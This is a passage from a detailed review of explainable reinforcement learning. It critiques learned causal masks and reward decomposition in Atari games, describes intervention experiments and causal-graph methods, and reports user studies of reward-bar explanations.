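They also found that the masks for ghosts and pills were often similar, and attributed this to the link between the two rewards. That link matters for long-term values, as with the key and the chest, but R-Mask's masks only have to predict the next reward. Once the ghosts are blue, that reward depends on the player and a nearby ghost, and the eaten pill is no longer on the screen. The two masks should then have little in common besides the player. A more likely cause is that R-Mask receives only the total reward and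 did not fully separate the channels, a problem that also occurred in Monster-Treasure.

The dot channel had different problems. Its predictions were relatively inaccurate, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the small size of the reward. With a squared-error loss, ignoring a dot adds 0.25² = 0.0625 to the loss, no more than predicting a ghost's reward 5 percent too low. The channel's masks were also seldom compact, and the researchers suggest that this is because dots lie all over the maze. But only the dots within reach affect the next reward, so a correct mask would be small, and a wide one includes things that the reward doesn't depend on.

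### Why the orthogonality scores can't be interpreted

The orthogonality score is meant to show whether the channels' masks select different parts of the screen, but it is unclear whether a high score is good. Lu and colleagues describe higher scores as better in the caption to their results, but in the text they prefer lower ones and cite the Lite version's score of 32.74 in Ms. Pac-Man as a sign that its masks are too alike.

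The formula doesn't resolve the question. They start from

I(s_c; s_d) = H(s_c) + H(s_d) − H(s_c, s_d)

and replace each entropy with the size of a mask. The joint entropy H(s_c, s_d) corresponds to everything that at least one of the masks keeps, which is their union. Subtracting the union would leave the overlap. The printed formula subtracts the overlap instead:

(|s_c| + |s_d| − |s_c ∩ s_d|) / |s|

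and this gives the union. Suppose each of two masks keeps 10 cells out of 100.

| | True overlap | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Identical masks | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Masks with nothing in common | 0 | 0.20 |

If lower is better, the printed formula prefers identical masks to separate ones, which is the opposite of what the score is for.

The reported numbers can't come from either version. Both give a share of the state, which must be between 0 and 1, or between 0 and 100 as a percentage, but the table has scores of −0.24 and −8.449.

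A formula with logarithms could produce such numbers. RD2's loss for separating channels is −Σ log D over ordered pairs of masks, where D is the weight that one mask keeps beyond the other. The loss is negative when the masks differ a lot and large when they are nearly identical. Lu and colleagues adopt RD2's entropy approximations, so they may have reported something like this loss. The nearly empty masks are consistent with this guess. Without padding, the filter sizes Lu and colleagues use give a 7-by-7 grid of features, on which each mask would have a total weight of about 0.017. D cannot exceed that total. With natural logarithms and six ordered pairs, a score of 27.42 gives a typical D of 0.010, which is within the limit.

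If the guess is correct, lower scores are better, and R-Mask separated its channels best of the four methods in Ms. Pac-Man and worst in Gopher. If the caption is correct, the ranking is reversed. The scores therefore can't support the claim that R-Mask's masks in Gopher are more orthogonal than Q-Mask's, so that claim depends on how the pictures look. The trade-off that Lu and colleagues see between sparseness and orthogonality is equally uncertain, and they report that it runs in opposite directions in the two games.

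### What RD2 found in Atari games

Lin and colleagues also tested RD2 on Gopher and UpNDown, a driving game in which the agent gets a reward of 2 for jumping on another car and 3 for hitting a flag. As in Monster-Treasure, RD2 received only the total reward. They report its predictions for two examples of each event.

| Event | True total | First channel | Second channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping on a car | 2 | 1.68 and 1.98 | 0.34 and 0.03 |
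| Hitting a flag | 3 | 0.13 and 0.35 | 2.85 and 2.78 |
| Filling a hole | 0.15 | 0.12 and 0.11 | 0.02 and 0.03 |
| Hitting the gopher | 0.8 | 0.21 and 0.24 | 0.61 and 0.59 |

In UpNDown, each event mostly activates its own channel. The channels in Gopher are less cleanly separated than they appear. The first channel, which Lin and colleagues describe as attending to the ground and predicting the reward for filling a hole, predicts about twice as much when the farmer hits the gopher as when the farmer fills a hole. Someone relying on that description would think that hitting the gopher also earned the agent the reward for filling a hole. R-Mask did better in the only Gopher state for which Lu and colleagues report its predictions, although that state involved both rewards at once.

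Lin and colleagues also made saliency maps from the gradient of each predicted reward with respect to the screen. In Gopher, one channel's map highlighted the ground and the other's highlighted the gopher. In UpNDown, one map highlighted the flag and the other highlighted the cars. They assign the flag to the first channel, but in the predictions above, the first channel corresponds to the cars. The numbering is arbitrary and may differ between runs, but in that case the maps and the predictions come from different trained networks.

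The main aim of RD2 was faster learning. The agents used the predicted rewards to train a value network for each channel. The team compared them with Rainbow, a strong variant of DQN, and with Lin and colleagues' 2019 method. RD2 learned more slowly at first because its early reward predictions were noisy, but it then overtook both. Each learning curve is an average of three runs.

One reviewer of Lin and colleagues' paper was sceptical of the large margin over Rainbow and of the unusual choice of games (Gopher, UpNDown, Asterix and Centipede), since settings tuned on a few Atari games may not suit others. The reviewer raised the paper's rating after the team's reply addressed the concern about the games. Faster learning is evidence that the split helps training, but it doesn't show that the channels mean what their names suggest, as the predictions in Gopher illustrate.

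### Judging masks by eye

There are no correct masks to compare against and no usable orthogonality score, so the case for R-Mask's explanations depends largely on how the masks look. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conclusions are subjective and leave a user study for future work. They also chose the examples, and they knew the rules of the game and what happened in the next frame.

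Other work on Atari relies on similar judgements. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) presents attention masks for the whole Atari benchmark and describes them as clear and accurate on intuitive grounds. It also finds that an earlier attention method produced apparently random masks in games that its agents had learned to play. Those masks may be poor explanations, but the agents may also be using information that doesn't look sensible to a person, so tidier masks don't necessarily describe an agent more accurately.

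An agent can also attend to something that a correct account of the rewards would leave out. Because Atari games give experimenters little control over what attracts an agent's attention, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used custom versions of Pong that looked alike but had different rewards. One version had a second ball that earned nothing, yet the trained agents kept attending to it and engaging with it in play. A mask trained like R-Mask's, to predict the reward from as little of the screen as possible, should leave this ball out. The mask would describe the rewards correctly, but anyone relying on it would miss the agent's habit of attending to the second ball.

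## Experiments that test explanations by intervening

An explanation of a choice implies that some changes would have affected the choice and others would not have. Researchers have tested these implications by changing the scene an agent sees, the weights of its reward channels or the actions it takes. Others have built causal graphs, mostly from recorded play, that predict the effects of changes.

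### Changing the scene

In Breakout, a good player knocks a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball can reach the top rows. Saliency maps of trained agents often highlight the tunnel, and researchers have taken this as a sign that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this idea by moving the tunnel. They used ToyBox, a set of remade Atari games that lets experimenters move objects and then redraws the screen.

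If the agent recognises tunnels, the saliency should follow a tunnel when it moves. But when researchers mirrored the wall of bricks, the pattern did not reappear around the mirrored tunnel, and mirroring the ball and the paddle as well did not restore it. When they slid the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. The saliency depended on where the tunnel was, so the presence of a tunnel alone did not explain it.

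This experiment measured where the saliency went, not where the agent sent the ball, so Lu and colleagues go too far when they cite it as refuting the hypothesis that agents aim at tunnels. The agent may aim at tunnels on only one side of the screen, or it may aim at all tunnels without the saliency map showing it. A direct test would count how often the ball enters the tunnel before and after the move.

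Atrey and colleagues did measure behaviour in another experiment, using the maze game Amidar, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. They reset the displayed score every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's total reward changed in all four cases, typically because the agent died early. The saliency of the score hardly changed, so the saliency map did not show this effect.

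In Amidar, the displayed score influenced the agent's actions. This matters for learned masks because Lu and colleagues treat the score as non-causal. The agent may have used the digits as a clock, since the game is deterministic, or unfamiliar numbers may have disrupted the network. Either way, an explanation that leaves out the score by design would miss a cause of this agent's behaviour.

The team also checked whether enemies become more salient as they approach the player. In recorded play, saliency maps made by blurring parts of the screen showed a slight effect, with correlations between distance and saliency ranging from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the team moved the enemies, the correlations were between −0.13 and 0.13, with no consistent sign. The pattern in recorded play therefore poorly predicted how moving an enemy would affect its saliency.

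Such tests were rare at the time. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. For one of the three, researchers placed an extra pellet beside the route that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training. The agent went past without eating it, which supported their suspicion that it had memorised the route. Other claims were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent in Seaquest had mistaken a diver for an enemy.

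### Changing the weight of a reward channel

Coup is a card game about bluffing. Each player holds two hidden cards, and each card permits certain actions, such as taking three coins. Players may claim to hold a card they don't have in order to use its action, and anyone may challenge the claim. A player caught bluffing loses a card, as does a challenger who is wrong. The last player with a card wins.

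Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, trained agents to play Coup with four reward channels. Winning earned 10 points. A successful lie, a successful challenge and tricking an opponent into a mistaken challenge each earned 1. The agent picks its action from a weighted sum of the component values:

a* = argmaxₐ Σ_c w_c Q_c(s, a)

In ordinary reward decomposition, every weight w_c is 1. The team calls the list of weights a strategy mask. This mask selects reward channels, while the masks in R-Mask and Q-Mask select parts of the state.

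In the most informative experiment, the agent trained with a weight of 1 on winning and 0 on everything else. It still learned to predict its rewards from lying, but the prediction did not affect its choices. After training, the team varied only the weight on lying, from −5 to 5, and ran 5,000 games at each setting. At a weight of 1, up to 70 percent of the agent's actions were lies. Higher weights raised the share further, and the agent won less and less often. At negative weights, lying fell almost to zero while the win rate hardly changed. When the team used opponents chosen to be difficult for each setting, the agent won less often overall, but the pattern was similar.

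Arithmetic explains part of this result. Suppose a bluff has a win value of 6.0 and a lie value of 1.5, while an honest move has 5.8 and 0.7. The agent bluffs when the weight on lying is 0, but the honest move has the higher total if the weight falls below −0.25. A large enough change in weight will therefore alter some choices, but it won't necessarily reduce lying. Lying fell because the network had learned which actions lead to it, so the experiment is good evidence that the channel represents what it is named for.

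It also shows that a channel can correctly describe the consequences of an action without being a reason for the action. The agent trained only to win still lied, but the lie channel had no weight, so it caused none of those lies. The agent lied when it expected lying to help it win. An RDX that listed both channels would wrongly suggest that the agent valued lying for its own sake.

Changing the weights also makes the component values less accurate, because they describe the policy from training. An agent that now avoids lying will also act differently later in the game, so its old forecasts of winning no longer quite apply.

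Keane and colleagues also trained one agent to value winning and lying, and another to value winning and challenging. They report that each agent got most of its reward from the two channels it valued. The printed percentages are consistent with this only if the column headings for lying and challenging are swapped. With the headings swapped, lying supplied 9.1 percent of the first agent's reward and 0.8 percent of the second's.

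Reweighting would be a useful test for R-Mask and RD2, whose channels a person has to name. If a channel really represents hitting the gopher, doubling its weight should make the farmer chase the gopher more and fill fewer holes.

### Changing the actions

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, ask why a whole policy succeeds or fails. They run a finished policy, add a small random shift to each of its actions and record the total reward of the episode. From many such episodes, they learn a causal model with only two variables. One is the total reward, Y, and the other is a cause, Z, which summarises the states and actions:

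Y = αZ + noise

The method learns a function τ that computes Z from an episode's states and actions, and a function ω that converts the shifts to the actions into a single shift to Z.

The small model should respond to interventions as the real system does, a property called *interventional consistency*. If we apply a set of shifts in the real system and summarise the outcome with τ, we should get the same probabilities for Z and Y as if we translate the shifts with ω and apply the translated shifts to the small model.

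Suppose an episode has two actions, A₀ and A₁, and the total reward is 2A₀ + A₁ plus noise. If someone raises A₀ by 1 and lowers A₁ by 2, the average reward stays the same. A model with Z = 2A₀ + A₁ predicts this correctly because Z doesn't change either. A model with Z = A₀ + A₁ and a positive α wrongly predicts a lower reward, since its Z falls by 1.

Two variables can rarely reproduce a real system exactly, so Kekić and colleagues seek approximate consistency by minimising the average mismatch over many random shifts. They measure mismatch using only averages and variances, and add a penalty to keep the distribution of Z close to a bell curve.

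An explanation would be arbitrary if many different versions of Z fitted equally well. The team proved that if an exact solution exists, it is unique except for the scale and zero point of Z. The proof assumes that random noise is added to each variable, that the noise in the states and actions is independent of the noise in the rewards, that Z has some effect on Y, and that the noise distribution meets a technical condition. The theorem by Locatello and colleagues, that observations alone can't determine the true factors, doesn't apply here because the data include interventions.

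The result does not show that an exact solution exists for a given agent. However, the team constructed a family of models that have one, and the method converged to the known answer in ten artificial systems from this family. The theorem also requires consistency under shifts to every state and action. The experiments with agents shift only the actions, so the theorem supports them only indirectly.

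In the first experiment, an agent has to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The task is symmetric, but according to the learned model, one policy earned more when the pendulum started at the bottom right and swung clockwise than when it started at the bottom left and swung counterclockwise. The average rewards from the two starting areas confirmed this. For a second policy, ω indicated that more negative torque late in the episode would raise the reward. The recorded motion was consistent with this, since the policy often let the upright pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then had to swing it through a full turn.

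In the other task, a simulated robot arm had to return table-tennis balls. It got high rewards when it swung back before the ball came and forward as the ball arrived, and low rewards when it swung forward too early. Balls were harder to return if they travelled towards the outside edge of the table or bounced close to the net. The team checked this against 400 missed balls, and found that more passed above the racket than below it, and more on the outside than on the inside.

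The evidence for the claim about torque comes from interventions in which the team shifted the pendulum's torque. The pendulum's starting position was random, which also allows a fair comparison. The team did not shift the ball's path, so the evidence for the claim about difficult balls comes from differences between episodes.

The method explains what an action contributes to success, not why the policy chose it. For example, it can show that more negative torque would have helped, but not which feature of the state led the policy to apply too little. It also can't be used as is on Gopher, because the game's actions are discrete and an action like "left" can't be changed by a small amount. For such games, Kekić and colleagues suggest perturbing the policy's parameters instead, and they expect images to need extra processing first.

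### Explanations from a causal graph

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019), experts draw the graph by hand and label its arrows with actions. A program then learns from the agent's recorded experience how strongly each variable affects the next.

The team's main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II with nine state variables and four actions. To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from the action to the rewards and reports the beginning and end of the chain. To explain why the agent did not act differently, it compares two chains. For example, the program's explanation for why the agent built supply depots instead of barracks was that the agent needed more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.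 The program compared the one depot the agent had with the three at which, according to the model, the agent would have built barracks.

To test the model, Madumal and colleagues used it to predict the agent's next action in six environments. The accuracy of the best version for each environment ranged from 57 percent, for a walking robot, to 95 percent, for StarCraft II. They also divided 120 people into four groups, showed them clips of the StarCraft II agent and asked them to predict its behaviour. Those who saw the causal explanations averaged 10.9 out of 16, against 8.5 for those without explanations and 9.0 for those told only which variables were relevant. Both differences were statistically significant, but the effect on trust was not. Better predictions show that a causal graph is useful, but not that the agent chose its action because of the causal chain.

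*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) removes the need for a hand-drawn graph. A person still has to list the variables, but the method uses statistical tests to find the arrows. It draws an arrow from one variable to a later one if the two remain dependent once all the other inputs are known. A network then learns how much each arrow matters for a given action. To explain the action, the program simulates the next few moves and traces the arrows to the rewards. In a StarCraft II task, the explanation for building supply depots was that they allow the agent to build barracks, which produce the soldiers that earn the reward.

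The team checked the causal arrows in a small environment with a known graph and deliberately misleading correlations. Their method identified 99.3 percent of the dependencies correctly, compared with 90.0 percent for a version that skipped the tests and relied only on the network's attention weights. Learned masks are similar to attention weights in this respect, so the result is a reason not to treat either as causal without a test.

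The rule fails if two variables always go together, like the gopher and a bird that always flies directly over it. Once one is known, the other adds nothing to a prediction, so the rule would produce no arrow from either animal.

Missing arrows are also hard to interpret because they can mean either that there is no influence or that there are too few data to detect it. In a lunar landing task, Yu and colleagues found no arrow leading to the variable for coming to rest, and concluded that resting wasn't an important consideration for the policy. In the StarCraft II task, they found no arrow from workers to money, although workers gather the money in that game. They attributed this to the agent having explored too little for the tests to detect the link.

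*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) looks for causal arrows between broader features of a game. For the strategy game MicroRTS, experts chose as features the number of units of each type on each side. For every pair of features, a statistical model predicts how one changes when the other is higher or lower and the rest stay the same. The program draws an arrow if at least about 95 percent of the estimated effects have the same sign. It can do this for the whole record of play or for a single state. With 14 features it took half a second, while two standard methods took 7 and 21 seconds.

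These estimates come from observation, not from setting a feature to a new value. They are causal only if no hidden confounder, such as age in the clinic example, influences both features. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain that confounding causes an error because an average over recorded play weights each value u of the hidden variable by P(u | s, a), whereas the effect of setting action a in state s requires weighting by P(u | s).

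Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller argue that their features, which are counts of units, include all relevant variables, but the agent also sees where the units are. Suppose that in half of all games with the same counts, the enemy's units stand next to the agent's base. In those games the agent builds archers 90 percent of the time and loses four workers. In the others it builds archers 10 percent of the time and loses none. The archers have no effect on the losses. But in the record, the agent loses 3.6 workers on average after building archers and 0.4 otherwise, so the graph could show archers as a cause of losing workers.

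A sensitivity check shows how much the graph depends on the threshold. Raising it from 90 to 95 percent removed five arrows, including the one from the agent's bases to its workers and the one from the enemy's barracks to its Heavy units. The rules of the game guarantee both links, because bases produce workers and barracks produce Heavy units. Raising the threshold to 99 percent removed three more, including both arrows between the agent's Heavy and Ranged units, which the team had interpreted in a local example as a trade-off in the agent's strategy.

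To test the graphs' faithfulness, the team used them to predict the agent's actions. In MicroRTS, the graphs' predictions were correct 86 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for a decision tree. In CartPole, a simple balancing task, the graphs were correct 91 percent of the time and the tree 94 percent. These figures cover only the moments for which the graph contained a cause of the action. The team describes the graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour and does not claim that they recover the computations inside the policy's network.

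Eight experienced strategy-game players then predicted what would happen next in MicroRTS, once with the local graphs and once with Shapley values and access to earlier states. All eight were right with the graphs, and four without them. If each person gave one answer under each condition, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in eight. One question was which type of unit would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavy units, which is close to asking what an arrow in the graph shows. The players rated the local graphs above 4 out of 5 for being understandable, satisfying and sufficient, but one needed help understanding the two-way arrows between Heavy and Ranged units. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller call the study exploratory.

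### How these methods compare with learned masks

| Method | Main assumption | What the researchers change | What it explains | What would count against an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, as tested by Atrey and colleagues | Highlighted objects matter to the agent | Objects in the scene | One choice | Behaviour doesn't respond when a highlighted object changes |
| Strategy masks of Keane and colleagues | The channels mean what their names suggest | Channel weights | One choice or the whole policy | The share of lies doesn't follow the weight on lying |
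| Two-variable model of Kekić and colleagues | One cause can summarise an episode | Actions | The whole policy | New shifts have effects the model doesn't predict |
| Graph of Madumal and colleagues | The experts' arrows are right | Nothing in the game; the model simulates alternatives | One choice | The model predicts the wrong actions or effects |
| Graph of Yu and colleagues | The agent has explored enough to reveal every link | Nothing beyond the agent's own varied actions | One choice | Setting a variable doesn't affect one it points to |
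| CausalXRL | No hidden confounding | Nothing, apart from a simulated example | One state or the whole policy | Setting a feature doesn't affect one it points to |
| R-Mask and Q-Mask | Causal and non-causal factors are independent | Named non-causal factors, during training | One choice | Changing what the masks drop alters the choice |

The graphs and the two-variable model mainly predict what follows from an action or event. Someone could confirm every arrow in the StarCraft II graph without learning whether the agent's network uses the number of depots. Masks are supposed to show whether the network uses a given part of the state, so a test of them has to change the state and observe the agent's choice, as the Amidar experiment did with the score.

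### The test that masks still need

If the causal model behind the masks is right, the agent's choices should respond to changes in the causal factors and not to changes in the other factors. An experiment could refute this prediction. The Fourier intervention on the score can't test it, because training uses that intervention to make the encoder ignore the change. Fidelity scores come closer, but they test only what the masks drop, using inputs that no real screen would produce. Lu and colleagues leave to future work an experiment that alters the causal factors until the agent's behaviour changes.

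A full test would edit the game and let it redraw the screen. Suppose one R-Mask mask in Gopher keeps the farmer and the gopher, the other keeps the farmer and a hole, and both drop the bird. If the masks correctly show what matters for both the rewards and the agent's choices, the edits should have the following effects.

| Edit | Predicted gopher reward | Predicted ground reward | Agent's choice |
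|---|---|---|---|
| Move the bird | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Move the gopher | Changes in some states | Stays the same | Changes in some states |
| Fill the hole | Stays the same | Changes in some states | Changes in some states |

A feature can affect an action's value without changing the agent's choice, so a single unchanged choice after moving the gopher would not refute the mask. The experimenter therefore has to edit many states and compare how often the choice changes after edits to what the masks keep and to what they drop. Suppose the masks keep the gopher and drop the bird. If moving the gopher changes 300 choices in 1,000 and moving the bird changes 10, the masks include something that affects the agent's choices. If moving the bird changes 250, the masks omit a cause. Repeating the comparison with shuffled masks of the same size would show how much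 of the difference is due to what the original masks select.

Rewards and choices need separate columns because R-Mask's masks could pass the test on rewards but fail it on choices, since its value networks take the full state as input.

For Q-Mask, the experimenter should make each edit twice, once with the mask held fixed and once with the mask recomputed for the edited state. If moving the bird changes the choice only when the mask is recomputed, the mask's pattern is passing on information about the bird even though the mask hides it. The test would therefore detect the kind of code that Jethani and colleagues found in other methods. If the choice changes even with a fixed mask, information about the bird is getting through small weights or through the wide patches that each feature covers.

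Atrey and colleagues warn against "fat-hand" interventions, which change more than the experimenter intended. For instance, moving the gopher next to the farmer might also hide a hole. If the agent sees several recent frames at once, the experimenter has to edit all of them, or the gopher will seem to jump.

Monster-Treasure avoids most of these difficulties and is small enough to test completely. In each of its 3,360 states, an experimenter could move the monster to any of 13 other free cells, which gives 43,680 edits. None of them should change the predicted treasure reward for any move. A harder version of the test would first train the agent with the monster and the treasure always on opposite sides. A mask can then correctly identify which parts of the state affect each reward but misidentify which parts the agent uses to predict it.

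## Studies with people and reports from practice

Editing a game can show whether an explanation is correct, but to find out whether it helps people, researchers have to give it to them and measure how well they do on a task. Milani and colleagues surveyed 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning and found user studies in only 16, as Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. Some researchers have tested reward decomposition in controlled trials, mostly with people who aren't AI experts. Others have reported what they learned from their own agents' component values, without a comparison group.

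### Reward bars and saliency maps in a tank game

The most detailed trial took place at Oregon State University. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues first reported it in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) and gave a fuller account in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They recruited 124 people, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken a course in AI.

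The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it controls a tank in the middle of a map and has to attack an object in one of the four quadrants. The agent gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its friends suffer damage. After destroying something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. The agent learned with a version of drSARSA and six reward channels, such as damage to enemy forts and destruction of friendly forts.

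The study had four groups of about 31 people. The control group saw only the game and the score. The second group also saw saliency maps, the third also saw reward bars showing the component values of every action, and the fourth saw both. The fourth group had 24 bars on the screen and five saliency maps for each bar.

Everyone went through the same 14 decisions. They first guessed which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did and their group's explanation. At the end they described in their own words how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions for four main ideas, worth 25 points each: the agent follows a consistent rule, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added small bonuses for further insights and deducted a few points for mistakes.

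The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). The published analysis of variance implies a gap of about 23 points. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both explanations for a significant improvement over having none.

This doesn't show that the maps add anything to the bars, because the conclusion rests on comparisons with the control group. When the team pooled the groups, people who saw reward bars did better than people who didn't (p = 0.012). About half the people in each of these two sets also saw saliency maps. The same comparison for saliency maps found a smaller difference that was not significant (p = 0.086).

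Much of the benefit of the reward bars may come from conveying one idea, that the agent maximises its score. Of the 46 people who wrote this, 36 had seen the bars. The idea was worth 25 points, so it accounts for a difference of about 10 points between people with and without bars. The whole difference was about 14 points, if scores varied as much in all groups as in the two for which the team gives figures. In the tutorial, the researchers had described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, which is close to telling people the answer.

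A subtler finding is harder to explain that way. The agent's component values included large penalties for harming friends, even for actions that attacked enemies. The trained agent never attacked a friend if it had an alternative, but drSARSA's forecasts still included the random attacks on friends it made during training. Eight people, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the predicted penalties were unwarranted. They were only 13 percent of those who saw the bars, but they had no AI training and still found a real fault in the agent's values.

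People who saw the bars also reported significantly higher mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007). The group with both explanations ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. The extra time its members took was also more than the sum of the extra times for each explanation alone.

This trial is relevant to causal masks too, because they also add screen locations to an explanation by reward type. In the tank game, adding locations made the explanation more tiring, and it remained uncertain whether they added any benefit to that of the bars. Masks might do better because they would give people less to look at, with one picture per channel instead of five for every bar.

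### Predicting the agent's next move

The explanations gave no consistent advantage in predicting the agent's decisions, which a person who understands the agent should be able to do. Each of the four groups, including the control group, did best on some of the 14 decisions, and nobody's predictions improved noticeably over the session. Participants had to predict each decision before seeing its explanation, so the trial measured whether explanations of earlier decisions help people predict later ones, not whether an explanation clarifies the decision it belongs to.

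Reward bars helped most on the three decisions where the map included an enemy tank. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy, which surprised most people. None of the six reward channels was for tanks, so people who had studied the bars could see that the agent got its points from other sources. Both groups with bars did better than both groups without them on all three decisions, but 77 percent of all participants got one of the three wrong.

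On three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. In one of them, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant in the control group predicted this using the enemies' health alone. A participant with both explanations tried to combine the agent's own health, the difference between friends and enemies, and the health of the targets, and chose the wrong object.

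In another decision, the agent had to choose among three large enemy forts and attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest. Everyone in the group with only reward bars got this wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the choice depended mainly on the agent's own health, which these participants could not see from the bars. If so, this is a practical example of what reward decomposition leaves out. But the other groups did no better than chance either, so saliency maps did not solve the problem.

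The reward bars also changed how people reasoned. Many who saw them predicted the next action by imagining what its bars would look like. People with only reward bars referred to the current state of the game significantly less often than the other groups. People who study predicted rewards may therefore pay less attention to the situation that produced the prediction.

By contrast, Madumal and colleagues' explanations from a causal graph improved participants' predictions of the agent's actions in StarCraft II. The two trials are hard to compare because the games were very different and the StarCraft participants chose from a short list of actions.

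### Identifying an agent's priorities

Reward bars have done better when the task was to work out what an agent values. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained several agents in the same game with different rewards. In a motorway game, for example, one agent earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane, while another earned most for being in the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent.

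The team combined a local explanation, which showed reward bars for individual states, with a global one called HIGHLIGHTS, which showed a selection of states where the choice of action made a large difference to the agent's expected return. People who didn't get HIGHLIGHTS saw randomly selected states instead, so each of the two online studies had four groups. After screening, the study of the motorway game had 127 participants and the study of Ms. Pac-Man had 159.

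Reward bars improved people's answers in both games, with p-values below 0.02 in the motorway game and below 0.001 in Ms. Pac-Man. HIGHLIGHTS alone helped only in Ms. Pac-Man. Adding it to the bars made no significant difference overall, but Septon and colleagues think it helped when an agent's priorities were nearly equal. Their examples are the motorway agent that preferred speeding up to changing lanes and a Ms. Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred ghosts to ordinary pills.

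| What people saw | Right about speed over lane changes | Right about ghosts over pills |
|---|---|---|
| Random states | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 30% |
| Random states with reward bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS with reward bars | 55% | 31% |

These examples are weak evidence for combining HIGHLIGHTS with the bars. The confidence intervals for the last two rows overlap in both columns, and in the second column HIGHLIGHTS did about as well without the bars. Guessing among three answers would be right 33 percent of the time, so no group did better than chance on the ghosts.

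Participants who saw reward bars did better overall than those who didn't, even though they saw less of the agent's behaviour: they had only still images, while the others watched short videos. But in Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers decided what each agent's true priorities were partly by looking at its Q-values, which the bars also display. Participants could therefore score well by reading the bars, even if the bars described the agent incorrectly. In the motorway task, the right answers followed from the rewards used in training, and the evidence for a benefit was weaker.

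Septon and colleagues also trained their agents with HRA, whose component values can misestimate the rewards an agent will collect. The bars might still correctly show which reward has the most weight, and this trial tested only that.

Towers and colleagues tried a similar task with an explanation that split the agent's reward forecast by time instead of by type. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. For each question, 100 participants saw a game state with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent had. One of the explanations used words and a chart to describe the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 moves, without naming their source.

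With this explanation, people identified the agent's goal correctly 34.9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Most of the improvement came from the agent that tried to lose a life, which people identified 50.5 percent of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people only had to notice the sign. For the other three goals, they averaged about 30 percent. People did better with a video of the agent in a similar situation (53 percent) and worse with a saliency map (22.5 percent) or a description of the next action (28.7 percent).

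The contrast between the two studies is partly due to labels. In Septon and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man study, each bar was labelled with a reward, such as "eating normal pill", and participants had to say which of these rewards mattered most. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited their task too well. Their result is good evidence that people can read labelled bars, but weaker evidence that the bars help them answer questions whose answers aren't on the labels.

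### Confidence, satisfaction and trust

People's opinions of an explanation did not reliably reflect how much it helped them. In the motorway task, reward bars improved people's answers but not their confidence or satisfaction. In Ms. Pac-Man, the three groups given reward bars, HIGHLIGHTS or both had average satisfaction between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7, but the two groups with bars answered more accurately than the group with HIGHLIGHTS alone.

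Towers and colleagues found the same mismatch. Of the four explanations they tested, their summary of expected rewards gave participants the second-highest accuracy but got the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding. When participants felt very confident about an answer based on it, they were right 35.5 percent of the time, hardly more than the overall average. With saliency maps, they were confident or very confident in nearly half of their answers, but only 24 percent of those answers were right. A designer who chose explanations by their ratings could easily choose one that leaves people confident in wrong answers.

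None of these trials measured trust in the agent. Madumal and colleagues did measure it, and their causal explanations had no significant effect. More trust isn't necessarily a good result, since the eight people who noticed the tank agent's unfounded penalties had a reason to trust it less.

### Finding faults in Lunar Lander

Component values are most immediately useful to people who build agents. Juozapaitis and colleagues wrote their explanation interface for these experts and used it to examine their own agents for Lunar Lander. Landing the rocket safely earns 100 points and crashing loses 100, while the shaping rewards that guide learning are smaller.

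The agents trained with drDQN and with the network version of drSARSA learned to land safely. To the researchers' surprise, the shaping rewards almost entirely determined the agents' choices. In one state close to the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the MSX for firing the main engine rather than doing nothing consisted mainly of the rewards for speed and distance. The researchers consider this important because designers want a safe landing and use the shaping rewards only as a means to it.

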